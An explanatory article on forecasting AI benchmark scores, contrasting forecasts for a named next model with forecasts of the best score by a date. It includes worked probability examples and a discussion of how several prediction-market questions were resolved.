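# Forecasting the next AI model's benchmark scores and forecasting the best score by a date

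## The two forecasting questions and where they came from

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. People who forecast benchmark scores usually ask one of two questions. A named-model forecast is about the score of one particular future model, such as the successor to OpenAI's GPT-4. A fixed-date forecast is about the state of the art on a stated day, such as the end of 2024. The state of the art is the best score that any eligible system has reached so far under stated rules.

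Eli Lifland, who forecasts AI progress, put both questions into one spreadsheet in early 2024. He invited people to copy it and predict how GPT-4.5 would do on a list of benchmarks. GPT-4.5 didn't exist yet, and the name was a guess at what OpenAI would call its next big release. It served as the successor model, which is the model that a question treats as the next generation after an existing one. People could instead make predictions for GPT-5, or for the state of the art at a certain time, such as the end of 2024. Lifland added that his own predictions for GPT-4.5 and for the end of 2024 would be "pretty similar".

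### What the template contained

Lifland asked forecasters for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentile of their predicted score on each benchmark. A forecaster who answers 55, 70 and 85 thinks the system has a 10% chance of scoring below 55%, an even chance of scoring above 70%, and a 10% chance of scoring above 85%. That leaves an 80% chance of a score between 55% and 85%. Only the 50th percentile, or median, was required. For yes-or-no questions, forecasters entered a probability in place of the median. Lifland strongly encouraged everyone to add their reasons.

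To give people something to reason from, he listed beside each benchmark the earlier scores of GPT-3.5 (the OpenAI generation before GPT-4), ordinary people, experts, and the best system at the time.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-3.5 | Human | Expert | Current best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that a web search won't settle | 28% | 34% | 74% | 60% |
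| WebArena | Errands on working copies of websites, such as a shop or a forum | 6% | 78% | – | 14% |
| GAIA | Questions with one clear answer that takes tools and several steps to find | – | 92% | – | 24% |
| SWE-bench, unassisted | Repairs to real faults in open-source Python projects | 0.2% | – | – | 13.86% |
| InterCode | Coding tasks in which the model runs commands, reads the output and tries again | 46.5% | – | – | 48.5% |
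| Anthropic's replication tasks | Five tasks on whether a model could copy itself and keep going without help | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers, as a rating relative to GPT-4 Turbo | −138 | – | – | 0 |

These benchmarks pose very different forecasting problems. The best system was 32 points ahead of GPT-3.5 on GPQA but only two points ahead on InterCode. A forecaster who expects the next generation to improve by the same amount again would predict a large gain on GPQA and almost none on InterCode, though the small InterCode gain may only mean that few people had tried hard at it. With five replication tasks, a system can only score in multiples of 20%, so the three percentiles also move in 20-point steps. Chatbot Arena uses Elo ratings, as chess does, and these have no maximum. GPT-3.5 was rated 138 points below GPT-4 Turbo, which means it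 would win about 31% of votes between the two.

The "current best" column also went stale fast. Lifland had 24% for GAIA. On Manifold, a prediction market where people trade on questions like these, the background notes to a GAIA question put the best score on 15 March 2024 at 32.33%, from a system that used GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI had launched GPT-4 Turbo the previous November. If the two figures are comparable, the record rose by a third with no new generation of model behind it. (They may not be quite comparable: the Manifold question specified GAIA's test set, whose answers are private, and Lifland's template had no such detail.)

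Gains of that sort come from elicitation, the work people do after training to get better scores out of a model. They write better prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, wrap it in agent software that lets it act step by step, or sample many answers and pick one. Lifland included elicitation in his resolution rule, the text that decides which result counts. A question would resolve on the best system that used GPT-4.5, enhancements included, six months after OpenAI released the first model with that name. He said the wait was needed because it can take a while for someone to run the model on the benchmark, and the enhancements take time to build.

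So even Lifland's named-model forecast depended on a date that nobody knew yet. The forecaster had to consider both the model OpenAI would train and what several months of outside engineering would add to it. That engineering matters little for a multiple-choice test like GPQA, but probably a good deal for WebArena, where the software around the model determines what it can see and click.

The template also made every question void if OpenAI never released anything called GPT-4.5. Forecasters therefore didn't need to lower their predicted scores to account for the chance that it would never appear. Someone forecasting the best score by the end of 2024 does have to consider whether the expected model will arrive in time, because the question resolves on whatever models are available. Lifland had a separate rule in case GPT-4.5 was released but nobody ran it on a given benchmark. That question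 would resolve as ambiguous, and the others would go ahead.

Lifland filled in the sheet himself on 17 February 2024, spending about two hours on it in all. He kept the results in a separate sheet and said nothing more about them in his post, to avoid pulling other people's guesses towards his own. The post doesn't give his numbers and the forecast columns of the public template are blank, so readers can't tell from either how many points apart "pretty similar" was, or whether he meant the medians alone or the whole spread. The difference matters because two forecasts can share a median while one has a much longer tail.

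### The same benchmarks without the model

Lifland mentioned that a similar tournament might soon appear on Metaculus, a site that scores people's probability forecasts. Metaculus' *AI Benchmarks* (2024) ran from 15 March 2024 to 1 January 2025, with questions by the AI Safety Student Team at Harvard, who credited Lifland's work as their inspiration. The large change was that it asked about the top AI models instead of GPT-4.5. When christian (2024) announced the tournament on 27 March in *AI Benchmarks Series*, the headline question was how capable those models would be in 2025. Two questions by romeodean (2024), *What will be the best score on the GPQA benchmark before 2025?* and *What will be the best score on the GAIA benchmark before 2025?*, the second of which covers tool use, counted models from any laboratory.

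Little else had to change in the wording of the GAIA question on Manifold, from the same Harvard series. It was about the state-of-the-art average score by an AI system on the test set, based on credible public results from before 1 January 2025. It kept Lifland's allowance for elicitation by permitting post-training enhancements, and it ruled out human assistance. Dropping the model's name also removed the six-month window for testing, so a system released on 30 December could be tested for only two days.

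Using a fixed date has practical advantages for a public tournament. Forecasters know when they will get their scores, no question has to be cancelled because a company skipped a version number, and nobody has to argue over whether a release is really the successor. *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) surpass 70% accuracy*, a market on GPQA, is about the successor, like Lifland's question, so its creator had to define "next major release" ("LLM" stands for large language model). The drawback of using a date is that the question covers the whole field, so a good forecast of the best GPQA score in December may contain almost no information about what OpenAI will release.

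### Who plans around which forecast

A company that trains AI models has to decide before launch what safeguards its next model needs. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a set of commitments that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the working groups for the Code's safety chapter. Each signatory writes a safety framework, a plan for handling severe risks such as help with biological weapons or large cyber-attacks. The company defines tiers for these risks and describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. For every risk with tiers, it also estimates when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier any of its existing models has reached.

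The company may give that estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution. It may draw on surveys, aggregate forecasts and estimates it has made with other developers, and it must state its assumptions and uncertainties. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample framework for developers that includes a section for this estimate, titled "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

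This question differs from the one in Lifland's spreadsheet. Lifland named a model and asked for its score, whereas the signatory sets a level and estimates when any of its own models will first reach it. The questions are still closely related, because a company rarely has many candidates for its next big improvement. The signatory's estimate therefore depends mostly on how capable the next model will be, which a named-model forecast predicts, and when the company will finish it.

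Companies have reason to forecast a model's scores before training it, partly because the safety checks take weeks. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for evaluating a model against most of these risks. Signatories also bring in independent outside evaluators, and the code gives the example of finding them through a public call open for 20 business days. Done one after the other, these steps would take at least eight weeks, not counting the time to build any new safeguards. A company can skip the outside evaluators if its model counts as no riskier than one that has already passed. One condition is that the new model scores no more than negligibly higher on the relevant benchmarks. The expected score therefore helps the company judge whether to schedule time for outside evaluators.

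Signatories test their models with state-of-the-art elicitation, which is a stricter standard than Lifland's. They adjust tools, agent software and computing time, and they fine-tune the model (train it further for the task). At a minimum, they match the elicitation that the relevant misusers could manage. A forecast of the score in the launch announcement is therefore likely to be too low for this purpose. Lifland's version, which includes six months of other people's effort, is closer to what a safety team would want to know.

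A government planning for 2027 has much less reason to care which company built a model. If it worries about cyber-attacks that year, the relevant system is the most capable one an attacker could get, and a forecast about one company's next release covers only part of the danger. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, the third meeting of the European Commission's taskforce of signatories dealt with how to estimate when AI systems might reach higher and riskier levels of capability, and participants considered combining different companies' estimates into an overall industry view. Such a view is equivalent to a fixed-date forecast. A record can't go down as long as the rules and the scores stand, so the chance that somebody has reached a given level by the end of 2027 equals the chance that somebody first reaches it in 2027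 or earlier.

Averaging the companies' estimates to get one for the industry would be wrong, because the industry reaches a level when its fastest company does.

Like the government, rival companies need to forecast the best score by a date for part of their planning. A laboratory that wants to know whether its release next autumn will look impressive has to forecast the state of the art at that time as well as its own model's score. Signatories of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* routinely do some of this work when they gather what the code calls model-independent information. The methods it lists include market analyses of what other companies' models can do and forecasts of general trends in algorithmic efficiency, computing power, data and energy.

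Lifland's parenthesis suggests that in February 2024 he thought one forecast could nearly answer both questions. He gave no reason, but the most likely one is that OpenAI was ahead and people expected GPT-4.5 fairly soon. The template's deadline was six months after GPT-4.5's release, so if OpenAI had released the model around the end of June 2024, both questions would have closed at the end of December. If OpenAI had also kept its lead, the best system using GPT-4.5 would have been the best system of any kind, and the two questions would have had the same answer. But OpenAI didn't release GPT-4.5 until 27 February 2025, the date of its *GPT-4.5 System Card*. That moved the template's deadline to late August 2025, eight months after the other question's deadline. By then, romeodean's GPQA question had long since resolved at 87.7% without GPT-4.5. When can a forecast for the next model substitute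 for a forecast by a date, and how large is the error likely to be when it can't?

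## How the two forecasts constrain each other

Call the next model M and the last day of the year T. The state of the art at T is a maximum:

best(T) = the highest score among all systems that developers have released, and somebody has tested, by T.

If M is released and tested by T, best(T) is at least M's score, because best(T) is the highest score any model has achieved by then. If M comes later, its score doesn't count toward best(T) and could be higher or lower. For example, a model released in March might beat December's record because its developers had three more months to work on it, or it might fall short because a rival released a very strong model in the autumn.

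The same inequality gives a minimum probability that the best score reaches x by the date. If M has a probability p of being released and tested in time, and a probability m of scoring at least x if it is, then the best score reaches x with a probability of at least p × m, because M's score alone would be enough. How far the true probability is above this minimum depends on the other models.

Researchers who fit trends to benchmark records use the same idea. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) counts a model as part of the frontier only if no model with a lower value on the horizontal axis has a higher score. When the horizontal axis is the release date, the frontier is the running record.

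The inequality holds only under certain conditions, and the condition that the model has been tested matters more than it seems. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports that most scores for leading models come from the laboratories themselves, and that independent checks follow weeks to months after release. If a question counts only independent results, a model released in early December could easily miss a year-end deadline even if its launch announcement included a record score.

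M and its rivals also have to take the same test under the same rules. If M gets 80% with a web browser and the record only covers runs without one, the record can still be 75%. Scores from different versions of a benchmark may not be comparable either. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares two versions of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Across seven systems, the newer values rose with the older ones with a slope of 1.206 on a logarithmic scale (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390). A system with twice another's horizon on the old version would therefore have about 2.3 times its horizon on the new one. The sample is small, but it's enough to show that an old record and a new score need to be converted to the same version before anyone takes the maximum of the two.

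The last condition is that M's score must be the one it has by T, because the score can keep rising afterward as people build better software around M. Under the six-month rule in Lifland's template, for example, a model released in October would get its final score in April, and that score could be higher than December's record.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. M has a 60% chance of being out and tested by the end of the year. If it is, its score follows a normal distribution with a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 5, so it has about a two-thirds chance of falling between 70 and 80. The best rival's score at year-end has a mean of 72 and a standard deviation of 6. The two scores are independent, so knowing one wouldn't help predict the other.

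The named-model forecast gives M a 0.50 chance of scoring at least 75 if it is released, because 75 is the median of M's score distribution.

The fixed-date forecast takes a few more steps:

1. For the rival, 75 is half a standard deviation above the mean. A normal variable gets that high with probability 0.309.
2. If M is out, the best score stays below 75 only if both systems miss. That has probability 0.50 × 0.691 = 0.346, so the best score reaches 75 with probability 0.654.
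3. If M isn't out, only the rival can get there, and the probability is 0.309.
4. Weighting the two cases by their chances gives 0.6 × 0.654 + 0.4 × 0.309 = 0.516.

So the two forecasts are 0.50 and 0.516. The averages are also close, at 75 for M given release and 74.9 for the best score at year-end.

This agreement is mostly luck. Having a rival raises the chance of reaching 75 from 0.50 to 0.654 when M is out, and losing M lowers it to 0.309 when M is late. At a release probability of 60% the two effects almost cancel, and at about 55% they would cancel exactly. With other release probabilities they don't:

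| Chance that M is out in time (illustration) | Chance that M scores at least 75, given release | Chance that the best score is at least 75 | Average best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.343 | 72.5 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.516 | 74.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.637 | 76.6 |

The named-model forecast is the same in every row because it assumes M is released. When M is almost certain to be released by the date, the fixed-date forecast is higher than the named-model forecast, because M's score nearly always counts and the rival sometimes beats it. When M will probably miss the date, the fixed-date forecast is close to a forecast for the rival alone.

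Even in the middle row, the two results can be far apart. Suppose M's scores have the same distribution whether or not it comes out by the deadline. When M is on time, the rival beats it by more than five points in about 15% of cases. When M is late, its eventual score differs from the year-end record by more than five points, in either direction, about 55% of the time. Overall, there's a 31% chance of a gap of more than five points and a 12% chance of more than ten. Even when the two forecasts match, grading one by the other's result would often be badly wrong.

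### More rivals, and what they have in common

The example treats all the rivals as one. With several separate competitors, the best tends to be well above the average because there are more chances for one of them to do well. For independent draws from the same normal distribution, the expected maximum is 0.56 standard deviations above the mean for two draws, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. Tables for the largest value in a normal sample date back to Tippett in 1925 (Harter, 1961).

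Each additional system raises the expected best score by less than the one before. Going from two systems to five adds 0.60 standard deviations, and going from five to ten adds 0.38. A forecaster therefore doesn't need an exact count of the competitors, at least when they're about equally good.

Competing models usually aren't equally good, which makes the arithmetic harder. *A Formula for the Expected Value of the Maximum*, a short note from Purdue University's statistics department, gives an exact formula for three independent normal variables with different means and spreads, and calls a similar formula for four or more extremely unlikely. In its example, the largest of 49 normal draws with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 averages 2.24. Adding one more draw with a mean of 0.1 and the same spread raises this only to 2.25, but if the extra draw has a standard deviation of 10, the expected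 maximum is 5.26. Similarly, a laboratory whose next model has an ordinary expected score can raise the expected benchmark record a lot if that score is very uncertain.

The other doubtful assumption is that the laboratories' scores are independent. Laboratories read the same papers, buy similar chips and train on much of the same text. If somebody publishes a better training method in May, most of the December scores go up together.

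The standard way to model this is to split each score into a shared part and a part of its own. Let ρ be the correlation between any two systems' scores, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that they rise and fall in step. For scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1,

score of system i = √ρ × (shared part) + √(1 − ρ) × (own part of system i),

where all the parts are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. The shared part adds the same amount to everybody, so it has no effect on who comes first or by how much. It also averages zero. The expected maximum is therefore √(1 − ρ) times what it would be for independent scores. Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how to get the correlated results from the uncorrelated ones, and Aksomaitis and Burauskaitė-Harju (2009), in *The Moments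 of the Maximum of Normally Distributed Dependent Values*, used this same split to derive formulas for the maximum.

With a correlation of 0.75, the square root is 0.5 and the advantage of a larger field halves. The points in this table assume a standard deviation of 5 and are illustrations:

| Number of equally good systems | Expected maximum above the mean, in standard deviations | In points, if independent | In points, if correlation is 0.75 |
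|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 | 3.8 |

Correlation between the systems' scores lowers the expected record but makes it harder to predict. With five independent systems, one laboratory's bad luck matters little because another will probably do well, and the record's standard deviation is only about 3.3 points. At a correlation of 0.75, it rises to about 4.6, close to that of a single system, because a bad year for the methods they all use tends to lower all five scores.

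In the worked example, a correlation of 0.5 between M and its rival would cut the chance of reaching 75, given release, from 0.654 to 0.582. The overall fixed-date forecast would fall from 0.516, which is above the named-model forecast, to 0.472, which is below it. At a correlation of 1, it would be 0.423. Unless the scores are negatively correlated, the forecast is highest when they are independent. This agrees with the general result that the maximum of normal variables tends to be larger when they are less correlated, which is the starting point of *A correlation inequality for the expectations of norms of stable vectors*.

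The correlation can also be negative, for instance if two laboratories compete for the same scarce chips. *Allocating Variance to Maximize Expectation* (2025) includes a limit for this case. Whatever the correlation, the chance that at least one system reaches a score is never more than the sum of their separate chances. For M and its rival, the overall forecast therefore can't exceed 0.50 + 0.309 = 0.809. The paper also proves that, for normal variables, the answer under independence is at least 63% of the true one, which limits how far a forecaster who wrongly assumes independence can understate the chance of a new record.

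### Late models and void questions

An uncertain release date affects the two forecasts differently. For a fixed-date question, the forecaster doesn't know whether M will be out by that date. A named-model question stays open until M is released, and if scores rise with time, not knowing when that will happen makes M's score harder to predict.

Suppose M's expected score rises by two points for each month its release is delayed, because the laboratory uses the time well, and the release date has a standard deviation of three months. Uncertainty about the date then contributes a standard deviation of six points to the score forecast. If M's score would have a standard deviation of five points even with a known date, the total is the square root of 5² + 6², or about 7.8 points. Uncertainty about the date therefore makes the forecast more than 50% wider, even with no change in uncertainty about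 the laboratory's skill.

A void rule removes a different piece of the uncertainty. If the question is void when M never appears, the forecast is conditional on release. It's easiest to see why in a prediction market. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay on using conditional markets to make decisions, describes a contract that returns the buyer's money if the condition fails. Suppose a contract like that pays a dollar if M comes out and scores at least 75, pays nothing if M comes out and scores less, and refunds the price if M never comes out. Take a 60% chance of release and a 50% chance of reaching 75 after it, and call the fair price c. The buyer gets a dollar with probability 0.6 × 0.5 and gets c back with probability 0.4. At a fair price this adds up to what the buyer paid:

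c = 0.30 + 0.4c, so c = 0.50.

The price of 50 cents does not depend on the 60% chance that M will come out. The chance that M will come out and score at least 75 is only 30%, so reading the price as that chance overstates it by 20 percentage points.

Forecasting sites can collect conditional forecasts directly. In Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), forecasters give one probability for a "child" question if a "parent" question resolves yes and another if it resolves no. In the launch example, the community gave Alphabet's market value a 56% chance of falling below a trillion dollars if Bing reached 5% of the search market, and 44% if it didn't. Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition is met. *Metaculus Introduces Conditional Continuous Questions* extended the format to child questions whose answer is a number or a date.

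That format would suit this problem, with "M is out and tested by 31 December" as the parent and the best score on that day as the child. Forecasters would give two answers for the best score, one if the parent happens and one if it doesn't. Weighting each answer by the probability of its case gives the ordinary fixed-date forecast, as in the last step of the worked example. The pair would also show disagreements that aren't visible in the separate forecasts. Two people can agree on when M will arrive and on the year-end record, while one thinks the record depends on M and the other thinks a rival will set it anyway.

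The difference between the two branches isn't necessarily the effect of releasing M. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* explains that a conditional probability describes what to expect after *observing* the condition, which may differ from what would happen if somebody brought it about. In the worked example, M's arrival raises the chance of reaching 75 from 0.309 to 0.654, and the whole increase is due to M because the rival is independent. In reality, a good supply of chips might both speed up M and improve its rivals. This doesn't matter for converting forecasts, which only requires knowing which outcomes tend to occur together, but it would matter a lot to someone deciding whether to delay M.

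Void rules can also cause errors in the conversion. Lifland's template was void only if GPT-4.5 never came out, so its forecasts covered late releases as well as punctual ones. The fixed-date calculation uses a forecast of M's score given that M is out by T. The two forecasts are the same only if late models score about as well as punctual ones.

There are good reasons to doubt that. Late models might be better, because the laboratory held them back to improve them, or worse, because training went badly. A laboratory might also shelve a weak model altogether, which removes low scores from a question with a void rule. In the worked example, suppose M averages 75 if it is on time but only 71 if it is late. Its overall chance of reaching 75 is then about 0.385. Using that in place of 0.50 gives a fixed-date forecast of 0.468, when the right answer is still 0.516. If late versions average 79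 instead, the same mistake gives 0.564. Either way, the forecast is off by about five percentage points, and the forecaster can't tell in which direction without knowing why models are late.

### Scores near the ceiling

On a test with a maximum score of 100%, the scores of strong systems bunch together near the top. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* models this with an S-shaped curve, which is steep in the middle and flattens near the ceiling. On this curve, a fixed improvement in underlying ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor, wherever the system starts. An improvement that triples the odds raises a score of 50% to 75%, but it raises a score of 90% only to 96.4% and a score of 97% only to 99%.

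The forecasts for M and for the best score therefore converge as the field gets close to the ceiling, even if the gap in ability stays the same. Both forecasts will then have small errors in points, but their agreement is little evidence that one could replace the other on a harder test. They can also disagree when the question is about a threshold. If M gets 97% and the best rival gets 99%, the answer to "at least 98%?" is no for M and yes for the best score.

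The normal distribution also stops working for scores near 100%. With a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of 5 points, it gives a 16% chance of a score above 100%. A forecaster can avoid this by working with the logarithm of the odds and converting the results back to percentages. The worked example doesn't need this correction, because 100% is five standard deviations above M's mean.

### Questions about when

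Since a record can't go down while the rules and existing scores stand, "the best score will be at least 75 by T" and "somebody will first reach 75 by T" describe the same event. The worked example's forecast of 0.516 for the end of the year therefore implies an even chance that somebody will reach 75 by a date slightly before then. If, for illustration, the forecaster also gives a 0.20 chance that the record will be at least 75 by the end of June, the chance that somebody first reaches 75 between July and December must be 0.516 − 0.20 = 0.316. Fixed-date forecasts for many scores and dates also give a forecast of when somebody will first reach each score.

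A named-model forecast has no such counterpart, because someone can know that M will score 80 without knowing when. The equivalence still holds within a single company if the maximum covers only that company's models, as with the dates that signatories of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* estimate for their risk tiers.

People don't always treat the two kinds of question as equivalent, though. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* explains that the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked half its respondents for the probability that a milestone would be reached by a given year, and the other half for the year by which it would be feasible with a given probability. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports that both AI experts and workers on the online job site Mechanical Turk gave later forecasts when they were given a year and asked for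 a probability. AI Impacts calls the evidence for this bias modest and doesn't know which wording gets more reliable answers. Those milestones were far more distant than next December's GPQA score, so the effect on benchmark questions could well be smaller. Still, if a forecast of the best score by December disagrees with a forecast of when the best score will reach 75, the wording may be the reason, and it's worth asking the same people both questions before looking for a deeper explanation.

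### Turning one forecast into the other

To get a fixed-date forecast from a named-model forecast:

1. Fix the benchmark version, the permitted elicitation, the accepted sources of scores and the date T, and make sure that both forecasts use them.
2. Estimate p, the chance that M will be out *and* tested by T. This means taking a forecast of the release date and allowing for the time it takes to get an accepted score.
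3. Estimate m, the chance that M's score by T will be at least x, given that it's in time. If the available forecast includes late releases or engineering work after T, adjust it.
4. Estimate r, the chance that the best of all the other systems will be at least x by T. Today's record counts as one of these systems, so r is 1 for any score that somebody has already reached.
5. Combine them. If M and the others are independent, the chance that the best score is at least x is p × [1 − (1 − m)(1 − r)] + (1 − p) × r.
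6. Repeat this for other values of x until there are enough points to read off the median and the 10th and 90th percentiles.

If the same causes affect M and its rivals, the formula in step 5 gives too high a result. Simulation is the easiest fix, and it's also the practical choice with four or more unequal laboratories. A computer simulates thousands of years. For each year, it draws a shared factor, then a release date and a score for every system, and takes the highest score among the systems released in time. The simulation can also make late models better or worse, or give r a different value in years when M is late.

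Forecasting the rivals may deserve more work than forecasting the score of OpenAI's next model, M. In the worked example, an error of ten percentage points in r changes the fixed-date forecast by seven points, while the same error changes it by about four points in m and about three and a half in p. The error in r has a larger effect because the rivals matter both when M is late and when M is on time but scores too low.

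Filling a gap in these inputs with a forecast for another benchmark can add a lot of error. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* relates scores on GPQA to scores on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked selection of SWE-bench tasks, across 34 models. The correlation is 0.72, but the 95% prediction interval extends 16.2 points on either side of the predicted score. A model with 70% on SWE-bench Verified would have a predicted GPQA score of about 82%, with an interval from about 66% to 98%.

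Going the other way, from the best score to M, means solving the formula in step 5 for m. If F is the fixed-date forecast for a score of at least x, then

m = [(F − (1 − p) × r) / p − r] / (1 − r).

With F = 0.516, p = 0.6 and r = 0.309, this gives the original 0.50, apart from rounding. Without an estimate for the rivals, we can use only the earlier floor on F, p × m ≤ F, which limits m to at most 0.86.

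The reverse calculation is also much more sensitive to error. Suppose the fixed-date forecast is two percentage points too high, which would be a very small error for a forecast of this kind. If M has a 60% chance of being in time, the formula gives m as 0.55 instead of 0.50. If the chance is 10%, it gives 0.79, because the rivals then account for nearly all of the fixed-date forecast, and dividing by p turns a small mistake about them into a large one about M.

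## Which model and which score a question counts

A forecaster can convert one kind of forecast into the other only if both count the same systems and the same scores. Question writers have defined these very differently. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher and forecaster, wrote several Manifold markets on "OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4)". Traders still disagreed about which model he meant after OpenAI had released several candidates.

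### Barnett's tests for a successor

Barnett counted the next OpenAI model that passed at least one of these tests:

- OpenAI's staff consistently call it "GPT-4.5" or "GPT-5".
- A credible source estimates that OpenAI trained it with more than 10^26 FLOP. (FLOP are arithmetic operations, and the number a developer uses to train a model is its training compute.)
- More than 70% of Barnett's Twitter followers consider it the successor to GPT-4, according to a poll that he might or might not hold.

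The name is the easiest to check, but OpenAI picks names for its own reasons. The compute test relies on outside estimates when a developer doesn't disclose the figure. An estimate can come long after the release, so a model that nobody had counted might turn out to have been the successor. Barnett had some control over the answer because he could decide whether to hold a poll.

Traders soon disagreed about whether o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in September 2024, counted. Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before they answer. On *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) surpass 70% accuracy*, one trader wrote that o1's 78.3% on GPQA had settled the market. Another replied that o1 wasn't a major release by Barnett's standard. This second trader thought that GPT-4o, from May 2024, might win a Twitter poll, but doubted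 that it fitted the spirit of the question.

GPT-4.5 then came out in February 2025 and passed the first test by name. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), its GPQA score was 71.4%, against 53.6% for GPT-4o. OpenAI put GPT-4.5 in the same line of development as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and o1 in a separate line of reasoning models. Barnett's tests work best if there is only one line. With two, and with GPT-5 arriving in August 2025, the answers to his GPQA questions depended on which model he picked:

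| Model counted as the successor | GPQA score | Above 70%? | Above 74%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.6% | No | No |
| o1 | About 78% | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 71.4% | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 | Above 74% | Yes | Yes |

Whichever model he picked, a score above 74% is also above 70%, so the 70% market should never have had the lower price. In April 2025 it stood at 66%, while Manifold's *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) surpass 74% accuracy* stood at 86%. A list of related questions on Manifold showed the two markets at 66% and 85% at the same time, so the gap didn't come from comparing different days.

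Anyone could have profited from this. To win 100 units of Manifold's play money, a trader would have paid 66 for YES on the 70% market or 14 for NO on the 74% market. Buying both would have cost 80 and paid at least 100 whatever the score, provided that Barnett counted the same model in both markets. A score like GPT-4.5's would have won both bets and paid 200. Probably nobody bothered because there was so little to win. Only ten people had traded in one market and sixteen in the other, and in markets that small a bet of any size moves the price.

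GPT-4.5's score had also been public for weeks by then. If GPT-4.5 was the successor, the 74% market should have been priced close to zero and the other close to 100%. Traders who paid 86% for the 74% market either expected Barnett to count a different model or hadn't noticed the release. We can't read either price as a forecast of how well a model would score.

The 74% market resolved YES on 28 August, probably in 2025. A trader on Manifold had argued for YES because of GPT-5's performance. Barnett gave no reason for the resolution in the comments, and nobody there mentioned GPT-4.5. He may have considered only GPT-5, or decided that GPT-4.5 wasn't a major release because OpenAI launched it as a "research preview". Neither explanation fits easily with his first test. The answer was NO by the plain wording of the rules, so a forecaster who had predicted GPT-4.5's score exactly would have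 lost the bet.

Traders on Barnett's other markets also seem not to have counted GPT-4.5 as the next major LLM. Manifold's *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) solve more than 2* was about the first five Project Euler problems (mathematical programming puzzles) to appear after the model's debut. A trader there wrote that GPT-5 had solved about half of the recent problems, but that none counted yet because they all predated GPT-5.

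Barnett's Manifold market on SWE-bench, *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) achieve over 50% resolution rate*, still gave a probability of 65% in July 2025. OpenAI had reported a score of 38.0% for GPT-4.5 that February, but this was on SWE-bench Verified, and the market's description referred to the full set of 2,294 tasks.

The definition of a successor matters much less for a fixed-date forecast than for a named-model forecast. GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 all count toward the record once they're out, whatever their names. In a named-model forecast, counting o1 instead of GPT-4o as the successor changes the GPQA result by about 25 points.

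### Other ways to say "next"

A question writer can avoid judging which models are "major" by counting every newly named one. A Manifold question about the months in which companies release models counted any newly named model or variant with its own identifier in the company's catalogue, such as o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5. It excluded routine updates and pure renames, and the model had to be available without individual approval. This rule is easy to apply, but the "next" model could then be a small, cheap one that nobody considers a new generation.

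FutureSearch's *By what date will OpenAI release a model* instead defines a "step change" by results, requiring the model to lead on more than half of the major benchmarks at once for at least four weeks. FutureSearch judged that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had not met this test. The test makes sense for forecasting a date, but it would distort a forecast of scores, because it excludes weak releases and leaves the forecaster predicting the score of a model already known to be good.

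Some questions about the next model also set a deadline. For example, Orrery's *Will the next GPT model released by OpenAI debut at a score* requires the model to debut with at least 1460 by 31 December 2026. If no model comes out by the deadline, the writer of such a question could sensibly resolve it NO or void it. If it would resolve NO, the price would also reflect the chance that the release is delayed past the deadline.

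### Whose result counts

A fixed-date question also needs a rule on which results can set a record. The GPQA question in the Harvard series on Manifold, like the GAIA one, counted any credible public result from before 2025, including blog posts and preprints.

A rule this broad can count models that nobody outside the company can use. The GPQA question by romeodean resolved at 87.7%, a score OpenAI announced for o3 in December 2024, about four months before it released the model. A question restricted to released systems would have resolved lower.

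Accepting many sources also tends to raise the record. Suppose a model's true score is 80%, and five groups measure it with independent errors with a standard deviation of two points. The highest of their results will average about 82.3%. A named-model question that relies on one specified source doesn't have this bias, though the source may have its own. Barnett used the first credible publication from OpenAI, so the answers to his questions depended on how OpenAI chose to present its model.

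Forecasters can misread public claims too. One trader on the Harvard question quoted o1's results on AIME, a mathematics competition: 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when the model took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 answers. The trader treated 93% as a possible GPQA score. Someone made the same mistake on Manifold's *Will a LLM beat human experts on GPQA by Jan 1, 2025?*.

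Traders on that second market argued longer about which GPQA questions counted. The market's creator had set "human expert" at 74%, a figure from the extended set of 546 questions, but developers mostly reported scores on Diamond, a subset of 198. Experts had scored 81.3% on Diamond, though a trader pointed out that the way its questions were selected had raised that figure. Experts recruited by OpenAI scored 69.7%. o1 scored about 78%, which was above the 74% and 69.7% figures but below 81.3%.

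One trader was about 95% sure that o1 with web search would beat the experts on the extended set, but gave less than a 25% chance that anyone would check. If the question had required a published result on that set, the chance of a YES would have been below 25%, however capable o1 was. The question's creator sold his shares to stay objective and eventually agreed to use the Diamond score.

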